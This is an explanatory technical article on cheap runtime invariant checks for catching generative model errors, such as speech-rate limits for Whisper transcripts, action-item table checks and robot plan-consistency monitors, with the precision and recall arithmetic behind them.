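# Cheap invariant checks for catching generative model errors at runtime

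## What an invariant check is and what it can show

An invariant check is a short piece of ordinary code that tests whether a generative model's output has a property that every correct output must have. The output may be a transcript, translation, table or chemical structure. Engineers run the checks at runtime, while the system is serving users and nobody has the right answer to compare the output with.

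If a speech recognition system receives a three-second clip and returns a thirty-word transcript, the transcript must contain words the speaker never said. Thirty words in three seconds is 600 words a minute, and people in conversation speak at about 150. Content that neither the input nor the facts support is called hallucination. A program can detect this instance of it with a word count, a division and a comparison, and nobody needs to listen to the clip or have a human-made reference transcript.

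Limits on speaking rate have rare exceptions. A few record-setting speed talkers have reportedly passed 600 words a minute in rehearsed passages. An engineer can ignore them when checking a clip from an ordinary phone call, and nobody can speak three hundred words in three seconds. A limit is a hard constraint if it holds for every correct output and a soft constraint if it holds for nearly all of them. With a soft constraint, whoever writes the check has to choose a threshold and accept that the check will sometimes be wrong.

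### What a violation proves

Write x for the input and y for the output. A property I is an invariant of a task if, for every x and y:

y is a correct output for x ⇒ I(x, y) holds

An invariant check is code that evaluates I for one input and its output, without calling another model. An output that fails the check is a violation and raises an alarm.

Every correct output satisfies a hard constraint I, so an output that violates I must contain an error. A pass does not prove that the output is correct, because wrong outputs can satisfy I too. Suppose a speaker takes three seconds to say that the meeting has moved to Tuesday, and the system writes "The meeting has moved to Thursday". The transcript passes a limit on words per second because six words in three seconds is a comfortable speed, but the day is wrong. An empty transcript would also pass, at zero words per second. This is a vacuous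 pass, which carries no information because the output contained nothing for the check to test.

A failed check proves an error only if the constraint holds as widely as its author believes, the code computes it correctly, and the recorded facts about the input are right. If a file header gives three seconds for a clip that lasts thirty, a good transcript will fail. The computer scientist Tony Hoare (2009), in *Retrospective*, made the same concession about formal proofs of programs, which cannot protect against errors in the specification itself. A failed check also does not locate the mistake. When the lines of an invoice do not add up to its total, at least one number is wrong, but the arithmetic does not show which.

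For some tasks, a few invariants fully define correctness, so passing all of them proves the output right. Sorting is the standard example, and Namjoshi and Zuck use it to introduce the subject in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*. A list is correctly sorted exactly when it contains the same items as the original and its values never decrease. Either check alone would accept a useless program. One that always returned 1, 2, 3 would pass the order check, and one that returned its input unchanged would pass the content check. A machine-checked proof, in which software verifies every step of an argument, gives the same kind of assurance for the exact statement it proves.

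Nobody has written down a list of testable properties that together define a faithful translation, transcript or summary. Each check therefore covers only some kinds of error, and the others go undetected.

### Four kinds of invariant

Most of the invariants that turn out to be useful belong to one of four kinds:

- Bounds. Some quantity in the output has to stay inside a range, which often depends on the input. The limit on words per second of audio is a bound. So is the rule that a probability lies between 0 and 1.
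- Conserved quantities. Something in the input has to reappear unchanged in the output. A table that a model has reordered keeps its rows, and a balanced chemical equation has as many oxygen atoms on the right as on the left.
- Identities between parts of the output. Two things that the model wrote have to agree with each other, as when the lines of an invoice sum to its total, or when the weekday in a letter matches the date beside it.
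- Structural rules. The output has to be well formed by the rules of its field. Brackets close, a data file parses, and a formula for a force comes out in units of force.

These categories overlap, and it matters little which one a check belongs to. Whether the check uses the input matters more in practice. Conservation checks do by definition, and so does a bound that depends on the length of a recording. Identities and most structural rules need only the output, which is convenient because the engineer doesn't have to parse the source document. However, a well-formed, internally consistent invoice for the wrong customer would pass every check that looks only at the output.

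A faulty output can also pass each kind of check trivially. Very short outputs satisfy upper bounds, copies of the input satisfy conservation, and outputs with no figures satisfy every identity about figures. A check of one kind often catches errors that another misses, so engineers tend to run several together. A set of checks that runs on live outputs is called a runtime monitor.

### Other ways to look for errors without the right answer

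Monitoring was common in machine learning long before chatbots, and the lack of known correct answers has shaped it throughout. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 studies and noted that true labels are often unavailable at runtime, so engineers watch for shifts in the data as a stand-in for accuracy. A shift across thousands of inputs can show that a model is probably getting worse, but it can't show whether the particular transcript a doctor is about to read contains an error.

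Three other methods do judge single outputs, and each has a different price.

An engineer can put the same question to the same model several times and compare the answers. This needs no knowledge of the task, which is its great attraction. Five answers cost about five times as much as one, though, and someone still has to decide when two differently worded answers agree. The method finds errors that vary from run to run. An error that the model makes every time looks like consensus. (Ordinary software shows the problem in its purest form: running an unchanged program twice may expose a passing hardware fault, but a bug will give the same wrong result both times.)

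The model's own confidence scores take almost no extra computation, since a language model already computes a probability for each word it produces. The engineer needs access to those probabilities, which not every commercial service provides, and a set of labelled examples to find out what score should cause concern. The score measures how expected the wording was, so it can be high for a false sentence, or low for a correct one that could have been phrased in four equally good ways. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) compared confidence scores with short hand-written checks on tasks such as detecting cars in video. The checks often caught errors that the model had made with high confidence, which a monitor based on uncertainty would have missed.

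A second model can act as a judge, reading the input and the output and giving a verdict. It can assess things that no short program can, such as whether a summary has reversed the point of an argument. But the operator has to pay for another model call on every output and wait for it to finish. The judge also makes mistakes, so somebody has to measure its accuracy before trusting its verdicts. If the two models learned from similar data, they may well miss the same errors. In the case of the moved meeting, a judge would need the audio, because the text alone gives no reason to question Thursday.

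An invariant check needs very little computation. Counting the words in a transcript and dividing by the length of the clip takes a tiny fraction of a second on any processor, costs practically nothing, and gives the same result every time. The alarm can also show why it was triggered, for example because the transcript has 600 words a minute and the limit is 300. For a hard constraint, the engineer doesn't need labelled examples to set a threshold. However, someone has to work out what the task guarantees, and do it again for each new task. Some tasks guarantee very little. A request for a poem about autumn, for example, gives an invariant check almost nothing to test, so the output has to be assessed by a judge model or a human reader.

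Invariant checks take so little compute that it makes sense to run them on every output and to use more demanding methods only on those that pass.

### Counting hits and false alarms

When an output violates a hard constraint, it is guaranteed to be wrong. For a soft constraint, someone has to measure how often the alarms are right, mainly using four numbers. For example, a team might run a speech-rate check on 1,000 transcripts, then have people listen to every clip to find out which transcripts are wrong. The figures here are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

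| | Transcript is wrong | Transcript is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check raises an alarm | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Check passes | 20 | 940 | 960 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that point to a real error, 30 out of 40, or 75%. Recall is the share of errors that raise an alarm, 30 out of 50, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that raise an alarm, 10 out of 950, or about 1.1%.

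People often confuse the false alarm rate with the share of alarms that are false. In this table, 10 of the 40 alarms are false, or 25%, which is more than twenty times the false alarm rate, although both figures count the same ten transcripts. A vendor's advertised false alarm rate of 1% therefore doesn't mean that 99% of alarms are right.

Precision depends on the base rate of errors. Suppose the same check runs on a better model that gets only 5 transcripts in 1,000 wrong, with recall and the false alarm rate unchanged. The check now finds 3 of the 5 errors and still raises about 10 false alarms, so precision drops from 75% to less than 25%.

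In the table, 5% of all transcripts are wrong, compared with 20 of the 960 that passed the check, or about 2%. A pass is therefore weak evidence, but not proof, that the output is correct, and how strong that evidence is depends mostly on recall. With a hard constraint and correct code, the ten false alarms would disappear and precision would be 100%, but recall could still be low. For example, a check that catches one error in fifty and never raises a false alarm has 100% precision and 2% recall.

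At runtime the operator sees only the right-hand column, 40 alarms and 960 passes. To fill in the rest, people have to label a sample by hand. If they label only the alarms, they can calculate precision but not recall, because the missed errors are all among the passes.

### Where the idea comes from

In June 1949 Alan Turing spoke at a conference in Cambridge to inaugurate the EDSAC, one of the first stored-program computers. His talk, *Checking a large routine* (Turing, 1949), began with a sum on a page that Leroy (2021) reproduces in *How can we reason about software?* Five four-digit numbers add up to 26,104, and because of the carries, a person checking the total has to go through the whole sum at one sitting. If the author also writes down the total of each column, the checker can test each column separately and then do one small addition. Turing wanted programmers to do the same for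 their routines by writing down assertions about the states that the machine could reach.

Hoare (2000), in *Assertions*, defines an assertion as a true-or-false formula in a program's text that the programmer claims will always hold when the machine reaches that point. Turing had the idea first, and Peter Naur and Robert Floyd each rediscovered it. Floyd suggested that strong enough assertions would amount to a proof that the whole program was correct. When Hoare joined Microsoft's research laboratory in 1999, he was surprised to find assertions all over the company's code, used to detect and diagnose errors rather than to prove correctness. Programmers ran them in overnight tests and removed those that used more computing resources before shipping the product.

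An invariant check uses only a neural network's input and output, because the network has no intermediate steps that a person wrote and can name. Ordinary programs do have such steps, and a programmer can put assertions between them. A neural network has no equivalent place for an assertion, or at least none where a programmer could write "at this point the total equals the sum of the lines".

The computer scientist Manuel Blum began developing the theory of checking programs from outside in 1988, partly with Sampath Kannan. *Fast Checkers for Cryptography* (Kompella and Adleman, 1991) reproduces his definition. A program checker receives a program P, one input, and a number k that specifies how sure the user wants to be. If P is right on all inputs, the checker must answer "correct" with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ. If P is wrong on this input, the checker must answer "buggy" with at least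 that probability. With k = 10, the chance of a wrong verdict in either case is below one in a thousand.

A trivial checker meets this definition by running another program that is known to be right and comparing the answers. That gains nothing, so Blum also required the checker's own work, excluding its calls to P, to grow more slowly with the size of the problem than the work of solving it. Such checkers often exist because confirming an answer can be much easier than finding one, as when a root is substituted back into an equation. Kompella and Adleman found a checker for modular exponentiation, the operation at the heart of RSA encryption, which raises a to the power b and keeps the remainder after division by m. The fastest known method needs a number of multiplications proportional to log b. Their checker needs a number proportional to log log b + log log m, plus some further calls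 to the program. It uses the rule that aᵇ times aᶠ equals aᵇ⁺ᶠ. The checker picks f at random, computes all three powers with the program, and tests whether the results satisfy the rule. A rule of this type, which links a program's answers on related inputs, is now called a metamorphic relation.

Checking a result with little computation sometimes requires extra output from the program under test. In the sorting example, one pass through the list shows whether the values are in order, but checking that no item is missing is, according to Namjoshi and Zuck, essentially as hard as sorting. If the program also reports each item's original position, one more pass is enough. In *Software reliability via run-time result-checking*, Wasserman and Blum argued for building checkers of this general kind into working software to make it more reliable and easier to debug.

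Blum's guarantee covers both directions, which is far more than an invariant check offers, but it requires a problem with an exact mathematical definition. Most of what people ask of generative models has no such definition. Namjoshi and Zuck list as an open question how to certify a machine-learning model when the specification of its task is imprecise or incomplete. An invariant check tests the output against only the part of the specification that someone can state exactly, so it guarantees nothing about the rest.

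Software testers call the wider difficulty the oracle problem. A test oracle is any procedure that distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect, and the term goes back to William Howden in 1978. Generating inputs for a program is comparatively easy to automate, but deciding whether the results are right is often the bottleneck. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, covers 694 publications on the subject up to 2012. Of these, 317 dealt with oracles derived from a formal specification, and only 56 with cases where no automatic oracle exists.

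The survey by Barr and colleagues also defines two terms that describe what an invariant check can show. It compares a real oracle D with a perfect oracle G that always gives the right answer. D is sound if everything it accepts is correct (D ⇒ G), and complete if it accepts everything correct (G ⇒ D). A check on a hard constraint is complete, since it never rejects a correct output, but it is not sound, since it can accept an incorrect one. When no automatic oracle is good enough, they write, the final source of the answer is a human. For the transcript with the wrong day, that would be someone who listens to the clip.

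## Finding a task's constraints and writing the checks

To write a check for a new task, an engineer has to find a property that every correct output shares, or nearly every one, and turn it into code. The work usually goes in this order:

1. List what the task must preserve, bound or balance.
2. Write each item on the list as a condition on the input and the output.
3. Decide whether the condition is hard or soft, by trying to think of a correct output that breaks it.
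4. State when the condition does not apply.
5. Run the check on outputs that people have already confirmed as correct.
6. Read every alarm.
7. Narrow the rule so that it stops rejecting good outputs, and run it again.

In one common office task, a language model turns a meeting transcript into a table of action items, with a task, an owner and a due date in each row.

### Action items from a meeting

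The prompt is a good place to look for constraints because it already contains some of what the developer wants, but not every instruction makes a good constraint. In *PROMPTEVALS*, Vir, Shankar and colleagues (2025) discuss a prompt that asks for no more than five highlights from a financial table. They count the limit of five as a good criterion because it is easy to measure, and reject "the highlights should be specific" because it is vague. They also accept a professional tone, but no short program can measure tone, so checking it requires a judge model.

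More constraints come from asking what would make a reader say that the table can't be right. It might give a task to someone nobody has heard of, or set a deadline in the previous month. For the meeting, a first list might look like this:

| Condition on each row | Kind | Hard or soft | Does not apply when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supporting quote appears word for word in the transcript | Conserved quantity | Hard | Never |
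| The owner attended the meeting | Conserved quantity | Soft | The row has no owner |
| The due date is not before the meeting | Bound | Soft | The row has no due date |
| The weekday matches the date | Identity | Soft | The row gives only one of them |
| The row has all the required columns | Structural rule | Hard | Never |

Suppose the input x consists of the transcript, attendee list and meeting date, and r is a row of the output. The middle of the table can then be written as two conditions. The row's owner must be on the attendee list, owner(r) ∈ attendees(x), and its due date must be no earlier than the meeting date, due(r) ≥ date(x).

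A table of action items has few hard constraints of its own, but an engineer can add one by telling the model to copy the sentence that justifies each item into an extra column. A program can then check each quote by searching for it in the transcript. Similarly, a sorting program's output is easier to check if it includes each item's original position. The quote check can't detect when the model misreads a genuine quote. If somebody jokes "I'll just move to Mexico, then" and the model records it as a commitment, the row still passes.

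Most of the other conditions turn out to be soft as soon as somebody looks for exceptions. Colleagues who missed the meeting still get work. An item can be overdue already, so its due date may lie in the past. Even the weekday can disagree with the date in a faithful table, because the speaker said "Friday the 12th" when the 12th was a Thursday. (An alarm there would still be useful to the person who has to meet the deadline, but it would not show that the model made a mistake.)

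Exceptions of this kind belong in the code. A check that returns only "pass" or "alarm" has to call a row without an owner a pass, which is a vacuous one. A third result, "not applicable", keeps those rows out of the count. After some revision, the check on owners might look like this in Python:

```python
def check_owner(row, attendees, transcript, nicknames):
    owner = row["owner"].strip()
    if owner.lower() in ("", "unassigned"):
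        return "not applicable"
    for name in [owner] + nicknames.get(owner, []):
        if name in attendees:
            return "pass"
        if re.search(rf"\b{re.escape(name)}\b", transcript, re.IGNORECASE):
            return "pass"
    return "alarm"
```

The check includes nicknames and searches the transcript because of steps 5 to 7. Suppose the engineer's first version accepts only names on the attendee list, and it raises alarms on 14 of 100 tables that people have corrected by hand. Since the tables are correct, all 14 alarms are false. The engineer reads them and finds that six involve nicknames ("Liz" for Elizabeth), five involve absent colleagues, and three involve tasks given to a team such as Finance. The engineer then adds a list of nicknames and accepts any name said in the meeting, including the names of absent colleagues and teams. The `\b` markers restrict the search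 to whole words. Without them, a search for "Ann" would succeed whenever anyone said "planning".

If the revised check raises no alarms on the 100 tables, that is only weak evidence of a low false alarm rate, because the engineer wrote the exceptions to fit those tables. A fresh set of 100 gives a fairer test, but even if it produces no alarms, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence). Narrowing the rule also lowers recall somewhat. The new version passes a row that assigns a task to a customer whom somebody mentioned in passing, which the attendee list would have caught. Neither version can catch a task assigned to the wrong attendee.

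Some checks need several rounds of this. Comparing the numbers in a translation with those in the original is a typical example, because languages write numbers differently.

### Six assertions on perception models

Kang and colleagues did the founding study of such checks for machine learning and called them "model assertions". Their software library, OMG, accepts any Python function of a model's inputs and outputs. They asked people who used models in four fields which mistakes kept recurring, then wrote six assertions. For each assertion, they checked 50 randomly chosen alarms to see whether the model had really made an error.

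| Assertion | What should hold | Lines of code | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| news | A face in one scene of TV news keeps the same identity, gender and hair colour | 39 | 100% |
| ECG | A heart-rhythm reading does not switch to another class and back within 30 seconds | 50 | 100% |
| flicker | A vehicle in a video does not vanish for a moment and return | 60 | 96% |
| appear | A vehicle does not appear for only a moment | 35 | 88% |
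| multibox | Three detected vehicles do not heavily overlap | 28 | 100% |
| agree | A car's camera and laser scanner detect the same vehicles | 28 | 98% |

The line counts include helper functions, such as one that computes how much two boxes overlap. Without the helpers, every assertion took fewer than 25 lines.

The rules draw on ordinary knowledge. The ECG assertion, for instance, comes from European cardiology guidelines that require at least 30 seconds of signal before a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation. In the video task, the assertions caught some wrong detections with confidence scores at the 94th percentile of all detections.

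The 12% of "appear" alarms that did not point to a model error came from the checking code. To detect that a car has appeared for only a moment, the code has to match the car's boxes from one frame to the next, and it sometimes matches them wrongly. If those mistakes count as hits, precision rises to 100%, but an operator looking for model errors would call them false alarms.

Fifty alarms is also a small sample, so even when all 50 are right, the true precision could still be about 94%. For television, the researchers used 50 hours of footage that their contacts already knew to be problematic, so precision may be lower on footage with fewer errors.

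Kang and colleagues did not measure what share of model errors the six assertions caught. The closest figure they report is for human labelling errors. They bought labels for 1,000 video frames from Scale AI, checked all 469 labelled boxes by hand, and found 32 wrong labels. An assertion that an object keeps its label from frame to frame caught four of them, or 12.5%. It may have missed some of the others because the labeller made the same mistake in every frame, such as always calling the same van a car.

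These models only classified or located things, but researchers have since tried similar checks on generated code, robot plans and language model output.

Two 2026 studies of checks on model-written code made opposite choices, one tolerating missed faults and the other false alarms. *Specification Before Generation* (2026) scored programs with nine checkers, each of which searches the parsed code for one kind of fault, such as storing money as floating-point numbers, which cannot represent ten cents exactly. The checkers flag only what their developers could defend line by line to a hostile reader. This deliberately lowers recall. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) ran five automatic checks on 610 programs whose final number was already right, to find those that had reached it by an invalid route. One check compares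 the program's solver with the solver in a reference run. The checks were sensitive enough to decide which programs a reviewer should read first, but not precise enough to decide which were valid. Because they need the reference run, they suit testing better than live use.

### Consistency over time

Four of the six assertions (news, ECG, flicker and appear) rely on the world changing more slowly than a faulty model's output. To build such a check in OMG, the developer supplies a function that identifies which outputs refer to the same thing, a function that lists which attributes of that thing should stay the same, and a number T, the shortest time in which a real change could happen and reverse. OMG raises an alarm when a reading goes from A to B and back to A within T seconds.

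The rule also applies to text. Suppose an assistant rewrites a table of action items every five minutes during a meeting. If a task appears, disappears and returns while nobody is discussing it, at least one version of the table was probably wrong. The constraint is soft because people change their minds.

There is a more elaborate version for generated plans. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes monitoring robots whose controller generates a short sequence of future movements, carries out the first few, and then plans again. If each plan covers h steps and the robot executes k of them, two successive plans overlap in h − k steps. A controller that is working properly should plan roughly the same movements for the overlap both times. For example, it may plan to go round an obstacle on the left or on the right, but it should not keep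 switching between the two.

Two single plans can differ by chance, so the monitor, called STAC, samples a batch of plans at each step and measures the statistical distance between consecutive batches over the time steps they share. It adds up these distances as the robot works and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using only successful runs, at the level 95% of them stayed below. The false alarm rate on new successful runs is then provably at most about 5%, provided they come from the same conditions as the old ones.

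In a simulated task where two robots close a box, STAC caught 99% of the failures and raised false alarms on 6% of the successful runs, including runs with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. On a real robot pushing a chair, with a threshold set using only ten successful runs, it caught eight of ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs.

These were mostly erratic failures. When the researchers chose conditions in which the robot failed without behaving erratically, for example by stalling or drifting off course, STAC caught only 44%, because a robot can make very consistent plans while putting an object in the wrong place. Agia and colleagues therefore added a vision-language model that checks from video whether the task is progressing. The combined monitor, Sentinel, caught 93% of the failures, and the false alarm rate rose by 7%. The extra model took 14 seconds on average to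 produce an answer, so it could not have prevented a collision.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) report much less favourable results for STAC in *Progress Probes P²*. They tested it on π0.5, a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and compared it with their own monitor and four recent systems, FIPER, FAIL-Detect, SAFE and Robometer. They measured AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gets 0.5. The figures below are for single moments of a run.

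| Monitor | What it uses | Trained on failures? | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | Planned movements | No | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| FIPER (action part) | Planned movements | No | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| FAIL-Detect (internal version) | Model's internal activity | No | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| SAFE-MLP | Model's internal activity | Yes | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Robometer (fine-tuned) | Video | Yes | 0.83 | 0.75 |
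| Progress Probe | Model's internal activity | No | 0.79 | 0.78 |

STAC did no better than guessing, and it scored 0.48 on whole simulated runs. The most likely reason is that a consistency check can't detect a model that fails smoothly, a weakness Agia and colleagues had already found. Bhardwaj and colleagues built one of the competing monitors, and another team might have tuned STAC differently, but tuning is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

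Their own monitor is almost as simple as an assertion. It estimates from the model's internal activity how much of the task remains, and raises an alarm when the robot falls too far behind the usual schedule. The estimate takes a few hundredths of a millisecond, but it requires access to the model's internal activity, which most commercial services don't provide. On the real robot, the two monitors that used only the planned movements did little better than chance.

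### How well programmers write checks

The quality of a check depends heavily on who writes it. In *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*, Leveson, Cha and colleagues (1990) gave 24 programmers the specification of an aerospace program and asked each to write checks from it. Each programmer then studied the code of an existing version of the program and added more checks.

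The programmers differed greatly in their ability to write effective checks. Some put a promising check in a place where it could not catch the error, and many checks reported errors that did not exist. Checks based on the specification alone were less effective than a combination of specification-based and code-based checks.

Even so, the checks revealed faults that had gone undetected in an earlier test in which 28 independently written versions of the program voted on a million random inputs. Leveson and colleagues attributed this to the checks' access to the program's internal state, whereas voting compares only final results.

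Anyone writing checks for a language model is at a disadvantage, because there is no readable code to study and every check has to come from the specification. Some plausible rules are also likely to raise false alarms, which is a good reason to test every rule on correct outputs before it goes live.

### Checks that language models write

Language models can now do some of this work, starting with listing the constraints. *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) looks at how a developer's prompt changed over time, because developers often add an instruction after seeing the model get something wrong. In one example, a prompt for film recommendations first asks for a "concise" note and later for one of no more than 100 words, which a program can check. SPADE gives each edit to GPT-4, which proposes criteria and then writes Python functions to test them.

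The system wrote far too many candidate checks, between 15 and 106 for each of nine applications. Keeping all of them rejected every output, good or bad, because in each application at least one check crashed or required something that no real output contained.

Even after removing each check that raises too many false alarms, the remaining checks can together reject too many good outputs. The combined false alarm rate of two checks is at least the larger of their individual rates and at most their sum. Twenty independent checks that each reject 2% of good outputs will together reject about 33%. In an application that suggested outfits, 67 checks each stayed within the researchers' limit of 25% false alarms, but together they rejected 88% of the good outputs.

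Shankar and colleagues therefore select the checks as a set. They use an optimiser to search for a small group that catches at least 60% of the bad outputs and rejects at most 25% of the good ones, and GPT-4 to identify checks that would catch nothing new. Compared with filtering checks one at a time, this lowered the average false alarm rate across the nine applications from about 32% to about 10%, and average recall from almost 100% to about 93%. For the outfits, recall fell much more, from 97% to 62%, while the false alarm rate fell from 88% to 22%.

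Those numbers are probably optimistic, because the optimiser chose the checks using about 75 labelled examples per application and the researchers scored them on the same examples. Many of the checks also ask a language model a question, such as whether a reply is brief, so they are judges rather than invariant checks. When GPT-4 wrote ordinary code for a vague instruction, the result could be silly. For "avoid unrelated ideas", it wrote functions that searched the reply for phrases such as "unrelated".

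Vir and colleagues studied only the listing of criteria, using 2,087 prompts that developers had shared publicly. GPT-4o's first lists missed an average of 1.35 criteria per prompt and included 1.1 that reviewers removed. After GPT-4o revised each list twice, once to add criteria and once to delete them, reviewers added an average of fewer than 0.02 per list and removed fewer than 0.2. Two small models trained on the finished lists beat GPT-4o by about 21% at reproducing them. That score measures how close the criteria are in meaning to lists GPT-4o had written, not how many errors the resulting checks would catch.

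Once a requirement is precise, turning it into code is relatively easy. *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation* (2025) tested four models on turning written rules about text strings into Python checkers, and counted a checker as correct only if it matched a reference checker on every sample. Three models scored 100%, and the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, scored about 98% in its weaker setting.

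Models still make mistakes when writing harder checks, and the mistakes that raise no error are the most worrying. *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks* (2026) tested models on writing rules that search Android apps for bugs. Some rules called functions that do not exist, which a compiler reports immediately. Others ran without errors but missed bugs they should have found. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), which examined model-written software tests, 15.6% of the failures came from a wrong expected answer. Tools that measure how much of a program the tests exercise cannot detect that mistake.

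Assertions about hardware designs can pass vacuously. They often take the form "whenever signal A is on, B must follow". *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (2026) warns that a model may invent a signal A that is not in the design. The condition is then never true, so the assertion can never fail, and the verification software reports it as proven.

Some newer systems screen for useless checks automatically. *FlyCatcher* (2026), which writes runtime checks for Java programs from their existing tests, rejects any check that contains no assertion and sends the error message back to the model for another attempt. *AssertCoder* (2025) plants errors in a hardware design and deletes every assertion that catches none of them. It then runs the remaining assertions on the original design to find false alarms.

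An engineer can do the same with the action items in an afternoon by replacing an owner in the corrected tables with an invented name, moving a due date back a year, or changing one word in a quote, and seeing which checks fail. If the engineer then swaps the owners of two rows, the table will probably pass every check in the list, even though both people now have the wrong task.

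## Checking transcripts against the audio: speech rate, silence and repetition

The checks on action items relied on the meeting transcript being correct. But the transcript usually comes from a speech recognition model, and it may contain sentences that nobody said. The recording limits what a correct transcript can contain. A person can say only so many words in ten seconds, and a silent clip contains no words. A program can test both limits with a few lines of code, but there is little published evidence on how many invented sentences these tests catch, and the results are not very encouraging.

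### Why speech recognisers invent sentences

Most of the research concerns Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. Its encoder converts up to 30 seconds of audio into numbers, and its decoder writes the transcript piece by piece, using those numbers and the text it has already written. The decoder is the same general type of language model as a chatbot's, except that it also receives audio.

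Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, explains that when the audio contains little or no speech, the decoder relies on the word patterns it learned in training and produces fluent sentences anyway. To return an empty transcript, it would have to produce its end-of-text marker immediately, which it rarely does. Many of the invented sentences are sign-offs such as "Thank you for watching", presumably because the training data included many captioned videos.

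Other designs tie each piece of text more closely to a moment in the audio. Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, damaged two such recognisers by bypassing the last block of the encoder. The models then produced garbled or repetitive text, and none of the 354 judged outputs was a fluent invention. This fits the idea that fluent invention needs a strong text generator, although a damaged encoder differs from a noisy recording.

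### How often it happens

The best-known figures, now mainly of historical interest, come from *Careless Whisper* (2024), in which Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 interview clips, each about one sentence long, through Whisper in April and May 2023. Invented text usually changed from one run to the next, so they compared two runs on each clip and reviewed the candidates by hand. About 1.4% of transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of those included something harmful, such as violence or a made-up illness. The method would have missed any invention that was the same in both runs, so the true rate was probably higher.

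Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and makes speech slow and halting. Whisper invented text in 1.7% of their clips, compared with 1.2% for a control group. On average, 41% of the length of their clips contained no voice, compared with 15% for the control group, and Whisper was more likely to invent text in clips with a larger share of silence. When the researchers repeated the test in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it still invented text in only 12 of the 187 affected clips.

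Speech recognisers from companies other than OpenAI also invent text. Koenecke and colleagues had concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI, because they found no comparable inventions when they ran those 187 clips through recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies. But for *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) paid ten annotators to label the output of seven recognisers, four based on Whisper and three from Nvidia, and all seven invented text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech, found invented text in the output of three newer systems. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) found it in the output of two language models that accept audio.

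| Source | Recogniser | Audio | Outputs with invented text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waldendorf and colleagues | Qwen-2-Audio | English parliamentary speeches | 1.1% |
| Koenecke and colleagues | Whisper (spring 2023) | Interviews | 1.4% |
| Waldendorf and colleagues | Qwen-2-Audio | Phone calls | 20.6% |
| Barański and colleagues | Seven recognisers | Difficult clips from earnings calls | 21.4–43.8% |
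| *Whisper-Aware LLM* | Qwen3-ASR, FunASR, Seed-ASR | Noise without speech | 25–29% |
| Zolkepli | Whisper large-v3 | Room tone without speech | 61.9% |
| Zolkepli | Whisper large-v3 | Music | 97.0% |

The rates vary so much mainly because the studies used different audio. Barański and colleagues picked clips on which the seven recognisers disagreed, so their figures are a poor guide to ordinary use. Zolkepli had only 42 clips of room tone and ran Whisper without its built-in retries. The rates also depend on what counts as output. Whisper wrote words on 61.9% of Zolkepli's clips, but the figure is 100% if a full stop alone counts.

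### Building a speech-rate check

The check divides the amount of text by the time in which somebody could have said it:

1. Measure the voiced seconds v, meaning the time during which somebody is speaking.
2. Count the words n in the transcript.
3. Divide n by v.
4. Raise an alarm if the result is above a limit.

For the first step, engineers use a voice activity detector, a program that marks which parts of a recording contain speech. Most of these detectors are small neural networks, so a check that uses one usually calls another model, though that model doesn't use the transcript. To use only ordinary code, an engineer can measure loudness instead, which works in a quiet room but fails over music or traffic.

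The speech rate limit has to be well above the normal speaking rate. Koenecke and colleagues give the average word count, total duration and duration without voice for each of their two groups, and dividing those averages gives approximate speaking rates.

| Speakers | Words per clip | Total seconds | Seconds without voice | Words a minute, total time | Words a minute, voiced time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
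| Control group | 16 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 123 | 148 |
| People with aphasia | 12 | 15.5 | 6.8 | 46 | 83 |

A limit of 300 words a minute, or five words a second, is about twice the control group's rate. In Python the whole check is short:

```python
def check_rate(text, voiced_seconds, limit=5.0):
    words = len(text.split())
    if words == 0:
        return "not applicable"
    if voiced_seconds < 0.3:
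        return "alarm"        # text over silence
    return "alarm" if words / voiced_seconds > limit else "pass"
```

Some invented transcripts fail the speech-rate check by a huge margin. Wilmet and Du (2024), in *What does it take to get state of the art in simultaneous…*, fed Whisper a 0.35-second audio clip and got back "Thanks for watching. I hope you enjoyed this video." That is nine words at almost 26 words a second, which is faster than anyone could speak even if the whole clip were speech.

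The choice between total and voiced time matters when a clip has long pauses. In one clip from Koenecke and colleagues, the speaker says "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper outputs "Take the bread and add butter", followed by an invented nine-word instruction to combine softened butter in a large mixing bowl. Suppose the clip lasts eight seconds and the speaker talks for two and a half of them. The transcript's fifteen words average 1.9 a second over the whole clip, which is slower than the control group, but six a second over the voiced time, which is above the limit. A check based on total time would pass this transcript, and it would be weakest for people with aphasia, whose pauses leave the most room for invented text.

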